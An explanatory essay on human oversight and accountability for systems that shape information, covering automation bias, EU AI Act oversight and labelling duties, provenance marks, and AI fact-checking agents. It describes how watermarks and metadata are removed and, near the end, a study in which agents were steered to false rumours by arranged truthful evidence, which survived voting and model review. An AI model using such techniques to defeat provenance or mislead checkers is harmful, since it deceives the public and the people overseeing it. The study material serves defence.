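# Human oversight and accountability when automated systems shape information faster than people can review it

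## What human oversight needs, and how speed affects it

Human oversight is the practice of having people monitor an automated system, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Governments and companies rely on it where software makes or shapes important decisions, such as who receives a welfare payment, whom a court releases before trial, or which posts a social network takes down. The practice predates present-day artificial intelligence (AI) and covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. It is appealing because software is quick and consistent, people can notice unusual cases and use their judgment, and combining the two seems to offer the advantages of each.

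Most research on human oversight concerns decisions about individuals, where the overseer has a file and at least some time to read it. Systems that handle public information are harder to oversee. They write text, make images, and rank or remove posts, and much of this takes effect before a person can review it. This can be called machine-speed influence. It is hard to oversee partly because reviewers run out of time, and partly because they judge an automated system by what they can find out about the world, much of which now comes from automated systems.

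### Accountability and the information baseline

Accountability is closely related to oversight. It exists when an identifiable person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question and judge it, and may face consequences as a result. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which calls that body a forum. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, for instance. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, because an agency that publishes its data makes scrutiny possible without any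 particular body having to carry it out.

Oversight takes place while a system runs, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards and begins with reconstructing what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies a standard to the conduct. A forum cannot apply that standard without the facts, and it cannot question anyone until it finds out who acted.

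Both practices therefore depend on an information baseline, meaning what a reviewer can rely on without rechecking: what is circulating, who said it, how many people said it, and whether the evidence is authentic. A moderator deciding whether a video of a riot is real, for example, assumes that news reports come from reporters, that forty eyewitness comments come from about forty people, and that the upload date is right. If she had to verify each of these first, she would decide very few cases. Provenance, which is evidence of where content came from and how it was altered, supports the baseline. Inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them or whether a person runs them at all, damage it because they make it hard to tell how many people said something.

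Generative AI can also weaken the baseline without anyone intending to deceive. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) contrast search engines, which return a set of documents for the user to compare, with language models, which return one fluent answer. They see less danger in the model's errors than in the user no longer having to evaluate anything. This point does not depend on their much more contestable thesis that language models have no access to truth at all. Even when the answer is right, the user has not seen which sources disagreed or how good they were, so a reviewer who works from such answers has one less way to notice when one is wrong.

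### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can sit in front of a system all day without overseeing it effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button gives causal power if it works. The team call a broken button, or a complaints channel that nobody reads, a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough for the task about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job too dull for any normal person to keep attending to. Fitting intentions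 means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must both fill posts with the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings may not want to, at least when the two duties conflict.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This is a conceptual proposal, not an empirical finding. Sterz and colleagues concede that words such as "sufficient" are vague, and that how much of each condition is enough will vary with the setting. The scheme is still useful for diagnosing problems. In it, for example, time pressure threatens both epistemic access and causal power. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and one who can override an output only for a split second may not reach the button in time.

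An unreliable baseline destroys epistemic access, one of the conditions for human oversight. Suppose someone oversees a system that filters fake images out of a news feed.

1. She cannot inspect the events in the pictures. She judges the filter by comparing its decisions with other evidence, such as press reports, the identity of the person who posted the image, and complaints from users.
2. Automated content enters that evidence. Some of the reports repeat one another, some of the posters do not exist, and some of the complaints come from a single operator.
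3. Agreement between the filter and the evidence now means much less, since the two may share a source. A fake that she cannot recognise goes into her records as a correct decision, and her estimate of the filter's error rate comes out too low.
4. She therefore does not know that there is a fault, or whether the filter is too strict or too lenient. Her controls work as well as before, but she has no grounds for choosing between them.

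*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents for the research institute Data & Society, similarly argues that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell when to press it. Unrecognised fakes also weaken accountability, because a court or regulator that investigates a year later will start from the overseer's records, where those fakes are still listed as successes.

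A reviewer could rebuild her knowledge by checking every piece of evidence from scratch. That takes time, and how much time she has depends on how much information there is to review and how fast it arrives.

### Three illustrative examples

The figures in these examples are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic plain, and they describe no actual system.

The first example concerns the base rate, the share of items under review that are in fact false, fake or in breach of a rule. A checker, human or automated, catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. It reviews 1,000 items. The share that are fake is 2% at first and rises to 25% once fakes become easy to make.

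| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 20 | 250 |
| Fakes caught | 18 | 225 |
| Fakes passed as genuine | 2 | 25 |
| Genuine items passed | 882 | 675 |
| Share of fakes among passed items | 0.2% (2 of 884) | 3.6% (25 of 700) |
| Share of genuine items among flagged items | 84% (98 of 116) | 25% (75 of 300) |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, the share of fakes among the passed items is *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]. The checker performs no worse in the second column, but a reader who trusts its approval now meets a fake once in 28 items instead of once in 442. The bottom row may be more troubling, because staff who work only on flagged items would see false alarms fall from 84% to 25% and could reasonably conclude that the checker was improving. They would have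 to look at unflagged items to discover that its approvals had become less reliable.

For the second example, suppose that an automated filter flags 100,000 items an hour for human review, and that 1,000 reviewers each handle 60 items an hour. They clear 60,000 items, so the backlog grows by 40,000 every hour. After eight hours it stands at 320,000, and an item that joins the end of the queue waits more than five hours to be reviewed. To keep up, the operator could hire another 667 reviewers or cut the time per item from 60 seconds to 36. Cutting the time is cheaper, but it reduces the reviewers' epistemic access.

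The third example is exposure before correction, the share of an item's total views that occur before a label, correction or removal takes effect. Attention to a post usually peaks early. If half of a post's remaining views occur every five hours, then half of the total have occurred after five hours, three quarters after ten, and 87.5% after fifteen. A correction that arrives after fifteen hours can reach at most the remaining 12.5%. To keep exposure before correction under 10%, the correction would have to arrive within about 45 minutes.

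The queue and the decay of attention together are worse than either alone. In the second example, an item that arrives 22.5 hours after the backlog starts to build will wait fifteen hours for review. Even if the reviewer then judges it correctly, seven eighths of its audience will already have seen it. This assumes that reviewers take items in order of arrival. A platform would do better if it moved widely viewed items to the front, provided it could identify them early.

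### What happens when a person reviews the machine

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers have fixed error rates and are short only of time. Experiments on people who work alongside automated systems have found further problems. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice even though contrary evidence is available. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational, not merely lazy, to turn one's attention elsewhere. A better system can therefore have less attentive overseers.

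Even experts are prone to automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when they could have checked information that would have exposed the fault. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a real-world case that Green describes, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. According to the research he reviews, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

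Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether reviewers catch big mistakes, and summarised the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take advice from either a statistical model or earlier human participants. Sele and Chugunova matched the sources so that their advice for each profile was almost identical, and truthfully told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

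When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, the figure rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to correct it by less.

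The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake, and Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the reviewer's expertise and on whether the reviewer can examine the system's inputs. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the students had causal power but very little epistemic access, because nothing in a short profile showed them which advice was badly wrong. A content reviewer with one minute and a doubtful baseline is in a similar position.

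Green's review makes the broadest case against relying on human reviewers. He collected 41 policies worldwide on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does, and an agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone approve the output without reviewing it. Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which in practice means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too heavily. Green compared these policies with the experimental evidence and concluded that the vast majority of studies find people unable to do what the policies expect. People override good advice and follow bad advice. Explanations can increase trust in an algorithm's output even when it is wrong. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations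 to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green sees a structural reason for this. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. The World Economic Forum article adds that reviewers lose their skill as the system takes over the work that kept them in practice. That is plausible, though the article supports it more with argument than with data.

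Green also cites some encouraging evidence, including an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He reports that people do better when they have to form a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's. Sterz and colleagues read the same literature as mixed. Much of Green's evidence also concerns forecasts about individuals, where nobody can look up the right answer at the time of the decision, whereas someone checking a photograph can sometimes find the original. Overall, the evidence seems strong enough to reject the assumption that a reviewer makes a system safe, but too weak to show that review is always useless.

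### Institutional oversight, and who takes the blame

Green also argues that if reviewers cannot do the job, a rule that requires them gives the public a false sense of security and gives officials and vendors someone to blame. His main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

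Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, with or without a human reviewer. The agency must then publish the justification, and may not start using the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it. For public bodies this looks like a clear improvement, since it puts the burden of proof on the people who choose to use the algorithm. It would apply less widely to systems that shape information, because social media companies are not government agencies and someone anonymously running ten thousand accounts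 would not submit a justification.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) had already named the position reviewers are in. She studied high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, and the press coverage that followed, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in its description of a session Elish taught that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

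On Sterz and colleagues' account, this kind of blame is a mistake, because a person without causal power or epistemic access was not morally responsible. People in that position appear to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. But an employer or a court may still blame an overseer who feels less responsible. The reviewer in the second example, whose time per item fell from a minute to 36 seconds, will make more mistakes, and they will be attributed to her even though someone else set the pace.

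### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most prominent legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build suitable measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

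- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

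Sterz and colleagues find that most of this list matches their own conditions. Override and stop functions give causal power, and understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access. The list hardly mentions intentions, which is normal for a statute. They also note that it covers the system's output but does not mention its input. This is a considerable gap for a system that sorts public information, because the authenticity of the input is in doubt.

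A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and *EU AI Omnibus*, from the technology site itcko, gives the examples of biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, the evaluation of employees and access to education. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Itcko's examples do not include ranking or removing posts, which the EU regulates mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms to explain moderation decisions, hear appeals and, if they are very large, assess the risks of their services. Article 14 is therefore more useful here as a statement of what lawmakers think oversight requires than as a binding rule for systems that rank or remove posts.

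Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. It will cover systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

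The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the October 2026 update of the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by the time of the update. Sterz and colleagues had warned in 2024 that Article 14 was too vague to apply without such standards, and that the standards might fail in court because effective oversight had no clear definition.

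### Oversight without reading every item

The backlog in the second example grows because a person has to look at every flagged item, but the definition of human oversight does not require that. Passi and Singh observe that if users had to review everything an AI agent does, there would be little point in having the agent. They describe three alternatives: setting the agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts; watching for serious failures while it runs; and reconstructing afterwards what it did. At the computational biology laboratory where they did their fieldwork, researchers give the agents repeatable tasks and then examine the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

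Sterz and colleagues also say that preselecting outputs aids oversight, since a person with fewer cases can learn more about each. In one technique they describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, this combination has been more accurate than a person choosing without the shortlist.

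Automatic stops and random audits also suit fast-moving information. An automatic stop, which stock exchanges use, halts or slows a system when a measured limit is crossed, without waiting for a person. People set the rule in advance, when they have time to think. In a random audit, people carefully review a random sample of decisions to estimate the error rate of all decisions, including those on posts that a platform left up. The work hardly grows with the volume. In the first example, auditors who drew 1,000 of the passed items would expect to find about two fakes at the low base rate and about 36 at the high one. They could tell the two situations apart whether the system had passed a hundred thousand items or a hundred million.

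Preselection and audits address the problem of volume but leave two others. With preselection, another automated system chooses what people review, and its worst mistakes will be among the items they never see. An audit finds errors after most of the audience has seen them, so it can improve later decisions but cannot repair those already made. Both methods also assume that a careful person with enough time can establish whether an item is genuine. Where auditors cannot do this, because the posters, witnesses and corroborating reports may all be artificial, they leave the fakes they fail to recognise out of the count, and the measured error rate is lower than the true one.

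## Fact-checking AI-made images and videos

Fact-checkers try to establish whether a doubtful item is genuine. They trace a picture or claim to its source, compare it with other evidence and publish their reasoning so that readers can follow it. They usually cannot remove anything, but their work adds to the information that moderators and journalists use.

AI fakes were once rare in the work of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, but are now routine. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, though the charity called the trend anecdotal. By October 2026, false content made with AI accounted for nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to its report *What's the harm* (2026).

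That quarter is better evidence of fact-checkers' workload than of how common AI fakes are online, because fact-checkers look at a tiny and carefully chosen part of what circulates. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, an article from the journalism institute Poynter, describes how they choose. In July 2025 Full Fact's AI tools found an average of 240,437 items a day that the charity, or one of a dozen organisations using the same tools, could have checked. The tools discarded more than 99% of them as opinions, predictions, repeats or claims too abstract to matter, which left several dozen for people to consider. AI fakes could be much rarer than one in four among the discarded items, or more common.

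### The Full Fact and Westminster study

In October 2026 Full Fact and the University of Westminster published *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the most detailed British study of what such fakes might do. The UK government funded it through the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project. The researchers assembled 112 pieces of false or misleading content generated or altered with AI: videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK saw these items tens of millions of times between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. The average was hundreds of thousands of views per item, although a few viral ones may account for most of the total.

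The study presents the collection as a snapshot of possible effects, not an exhaustive sample. Its percentages describe only these 112 items and do not measure what share of all AI fakes is dangerous.

To classify the items, the researchers used a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a visiting researcher at Westminster who founded the organisation Africa Check. He developed it from a four-year review of the literature and 250 examples of false information in Africa. As CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* explains (CAMRI is a media research institute at the university), the model asks three questions in order:

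1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Would enough people believe it to bring about the consequence in question?
3. Would those people have the capacity and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

Some harms require a fake image or video to fool more people than others do. One person who believes it can take a useless medicine or attack a stranger, but changing the result of an election may require thousands of believers.

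Of the 112 items, 94 (83.9%) created a substantively false or misleading understanding, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential for specific consequences and that the other 66 (58.9%) had little or none. If all 46 were among the 94, as the order of the questions implies, about half of the substantively false or misleading items were unlikely to have specific consequences.

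The 46 items include some that could cause harm and others that may already have caused or contributed to it, so the study does not establish how many caused harm. It also counts possible outcomes by who might suffer them. One concerned a specific individual, eight concerned people in no particular group (such as scam victims), ten concerned a community such as Muslims, Jews or trans people, and 39 concerned a large part of society or all of it. This last group, two thirds of the total, includes shifts in political attitudes and climate policy. These outcomes are the hardest to confirm because so many other things affect public opinion.

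Some evidence on the model's reliability comes from a six-month trial in 2024, in which Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact helped turn it into questionnaires and tried them on 100 false claims. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studying the trial found that the questions helped fact-checkers concentrate on consequential claims, but that it was hard for different people and organisations to apply the model consistently. They recommended keeping records of all the claims, including the apparently harmless ones, to test the predictions against events. Until somebody does this on a large scale, "potential for harm" is an informed forecast. It seems useful for deciding what to check first, but much less useful for deciding how worried a country should be.

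### Are the fears exaggerated?

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that people already worry too much about generative AI making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals. According to the paper, false content was abundant before AI, and most people see little of it because a small minority who want it consume most of it. If demand stays the same, extra supply changes little. Quality also matters less than one might expect, since a false caption on a real photograph often convinces someone inclined to believe it.

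Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reached a similar conclusion from cases. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and thought people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Full Fact's experience partly supports this. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), the charity says in its 2026 annual report that the misuse of genuine information is a more common problem than fabrication.

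*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts with others among 91,452 posts that users of the social network X had flagged as misleading. The AI-generated posts tended to be more entertaining and to come from smaller accounts, and they were more likely to go viral. They were also slightly less believable and slightly less harmful. The sample may be missing the most believable AI-generated posts, because no one would have flagged a fake that fooled everyone.

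The two sides disagree less than they appear to. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* distinguishes the effort put into disinformation from the exposure it gets and the effect it has, and describes the available evidence as limited. Full Fact and Westminster show that exposure is large and forecast the effects. The sceptics mostly doubt that exposure leads to effects, and the 66 items with little or no potential are consistent with that. Their argument about demand seems sound, but their argument about quality has weakened since 2023 because generators have improved so much.

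But both sides are mainly discussing whether fakes change what people believe, and fakes can weaken oversight without changing anyone's beliefs. A fake that persuades nobody still takes up fact-checkers' time, and as the share of images and videos that are fake grows, every "genuine" verdict becomes less reliable.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

It is now difficult to tell a fake recording from a real one by eye. In a YouGov poll reported by Gulf Today, only 3% of the British public said they find it very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine or AI-generated. In October 2025, a fake video claimed that the Conservative MP George Freeman was defecting to Reform UK. He went to the police, who told him that it did not meet the legal test for a crime. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the UK government has since rejected calls in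 the House of Lords to ban such videos, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what is real.

Origin marks are provenance information included in an image or video. They are meant to let a reviewer look up where the content came from instead of inferring its origin from the pixels. The two main types are signed metadata and watermarks.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the image. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies present it to users as Content Credentials.

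1. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes down what it did, for example that it captured the image at a certain time, cropped it or generated it.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anything in the image changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
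4. A program that edits the image later can add its own signed record and refer back to the earlier one, which builds up a history.
5. Anyone with suitable software can verify the signature, compute the hash again and compare the two. If they differ, someone has changed the image since the last signature.

A valid provenance record is strong evidence of who signed a file and whether it has changed. It doesn't show that the scene is what a caption claims, and a signed photograph could be a photograph of a screen. The record is also very easy to lose, and removing all of it leaves no trace, unlike tampering with it. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, many apps and platforms delete metadata when they compress an upload, and free software can remove it in seconds.

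A watermark is part of the content itself. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to pixels throughout the picture, too slight for a person to notice, and a second network detects the resulting pattern. Both are trained on cropped, filtered and compressed copies so that the mark withstands ordinary handling, and it can survive a screenshot that would destroy a C2PA record. For text, SynthID slightly changes how the model selects among suitable words, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find in a long enough passage.

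Watermarks are harder to lose, but they aren't permanent. Heavy editing weakens them, and paraphrasing or translating a text can remove its watermark. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes an attack that removes an image's watermark by adding random noise and then using another AI model to reconstruct a clean version that looks much the same. A detector also recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so a negative result from SynthID doesn't show whether content came from a generator that uses a different watermark or none.

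A reviewer who finds no AI mark on an image cannot tell whether it is an ordinary photograph, the output of a generator that adds no mark, or an AI-made image whose mark someone removed. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of 1,000 images are AI-made, that 100 of those still carry a readable mark when they reach her, and that no genuine image carries one. After she sets aside the 100 marked images, 150 of the remaining 900 are still AI-made, so the absence of a mark has lowered the chance that an image is AI-made only from 25% to about 17%. Software should therefore never display "no AI mark found" as "genuine".

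A positive result also needs careful interpretation. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an image of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. A SynthID check showed that someone had made or edited the image with AI, but not which part. Kennedy did wear a back brace. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could also make a trivial change with an AI editor that adds a watermark, then point to the watermark.

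### From marks to labels

Marks do not help ordinary viewers unless a platform reads them and displays a label, and tests in 2025 found that platforms often did not. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found correct labels on only 30%. The Washington Post uploaded one video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The Post tested only one video, but its result is consistent with Indicator's larger test. In both cases the platforms were mostly at fault, since the content came from companies that had promised to mark it.

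People who publish AI content do not reliably disclose it. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 midterm campaign. More than 70% had no AI disclosure, Fortune reported that month. The true share could be higher, because AI videos are harder to identify without a disclosure.

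The EU has gone furthest in making disclosure a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* summarizes its requirements. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless the text is under human editorial control.

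The marking duty is very new for most generators. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Images made before 2 August never need a mark, so a large amount of unmarked AI content can lawfully keep circulating.

Guidance and enforcement are formally in place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and helps companies comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) notes that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* warns that they may interpret the article differently.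 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This puts a duty on an identifiable company and empowers a body to punish breaches, both of which are often missing in this field. But the Act does not count someone who uses a generator for purely personal purposes as a deployer, and an anonymous propagandist who runs a downloaded model has little reason to obey it. Article 50 also puts its duties on those who supply and use generators, and does not itself require a social network to read the mark or show a label. The 2025 tests suggest that this last gap matters a good deal. Viewers would remain uninformed if platforms kept ignoring the marks, even if the generators' suppliers and users complied fully.

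### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. As the public hears about more fabricated videos, a politician who appears in a genuine one can more plausibly call it fake, and needs no technology to do so.

The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real misconduct by politicians, followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation, an apology, or no response. The false claim raised support for the politician across party lines and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video of the misconduct, and it did not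 reduce general trust in the media.

The result for video is encouraging, though it may not last. Convincing fake video was much less familiar when the participants answered, and their confidence in video may have depended on that. The experiments also tested only one denial of one story, so they could not show what happens after years in which many denials turn out to be true. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) had reported a slower effect in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

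People may doubt a real image even when no one has tried to deceive them. During the Scottish election campaign in May 2026, the Scottish National Party edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard behind him clearer. The edit left distortions, and some social media users questioned whether the picture was real. It did show a real event, as Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) explains. One photograph cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates a weakness of labelling images as either "made with AI" or "genuine". If AI had made the edit, both labels would have been misleading.

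Signed metadata is a better remedy than watermarks on AI content when people dismiss real images as fake. A photographer whose camera signed the original can produce a record that anyone disputing the image has to explain. However, if newsrooms and courts come to expect such records, they may start to distrust pictures without them. That could lead reviewers to discount most genuine evidence, because most witnesses to a riot or a police shooting will use whatever phone they have with them, and it may not sign images.

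### Fact-checking by AI

If fakes are cheap to make and marks are unreliable, somebody still has to check images and videos, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher, spent about a month building a fact-checking agent and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026 he gave it 82 new photographs from X, some authentic, some fake and some miscaptioned. He left it to run overnight, and it was just finishing the next morning.

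Many of the checks connected a new post to an older fact-check, as human fact-checkers often do. Others involved original research. One image supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber since about 2009. It also noticed green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American shops until June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress, it found the original photograph from a film set in Melbourne. Cena had the same paper in his hand and the same car behind him in both pictures, which showed that someone had changed the clothes.

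The agent could not read SynthID watermarks, so Caulfield checked for them by hand in a couple of the cases, which took about thirty seconds each. This suggests that watermarks and research complement each other, since the watermark quickly settled whether AI was involved and the research established what was false about the claim.

Caulfield thinks the checks were far better than most people could manage, and predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a batched, AI-driven process. The demonstration is strong evidence that the work can be done at this speed, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because Caulfield built the agent, judged its output himself, and gives no error rate against an independent answer key. He also says the results need human validation. At five minutes each, validating 82 checks would take nearly seven hours, and the validator would be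 prone to automation bias. A random audit would help, in which a fact-checker redoes a few cases from the beginning before seeing the agent's answers.

The tools the public uses have a worse record. Full Fact found that in November 2025 both Grok, the chatbot on X, and the AI summaries in Google Lens treated fake pictures of a train attack in Huntingdon as real. Two months earlier, Grok had made the opposite error by dating a police video of a London rally to 2020. The effect resembled the liar's dividend, where someone discredits real footage by calling it fake, except that nobody had lied. In an August 2026 test by Full Fact (2026), several models again gave misinformation about fakes in circulation, both before and after Full Fact had published its own checks of them. These failures don't refute Caulfield, because chatbots that answer in seconds are different from an agent that works all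 night, but they show that chatbots can still give wrong answers after a fact-check has been published.

An AI checker also depends on its sources, and some are unreliable in ways that are hard to detect from a single page. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, from a network of investigative journalists, describes the news site Futurism's investigation of a company that had bought dozens of legitimate news publications. The company ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author names and later admitted that the bylines did not belong to real people. An AI checker that treated each byline as an independent source could mistake this one company for more than 50 sources.

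Even true sources can mislead an agent. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful fragments about news events to hint at a rumour that none of them established. Most of the 14 models they tested usually accepted the rumour. In one case, posts about an attack placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death, and the model concluded that he had been the first victim. Most of the errors remained when several agents took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports, because all of them worked from the same misleading selection. The experiment used a simulated feed and an adversary who had prepared for each rumour, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the result is a serious objection to the idea that adding more AI checkers can make AI checking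 safe.

### The Pravda network

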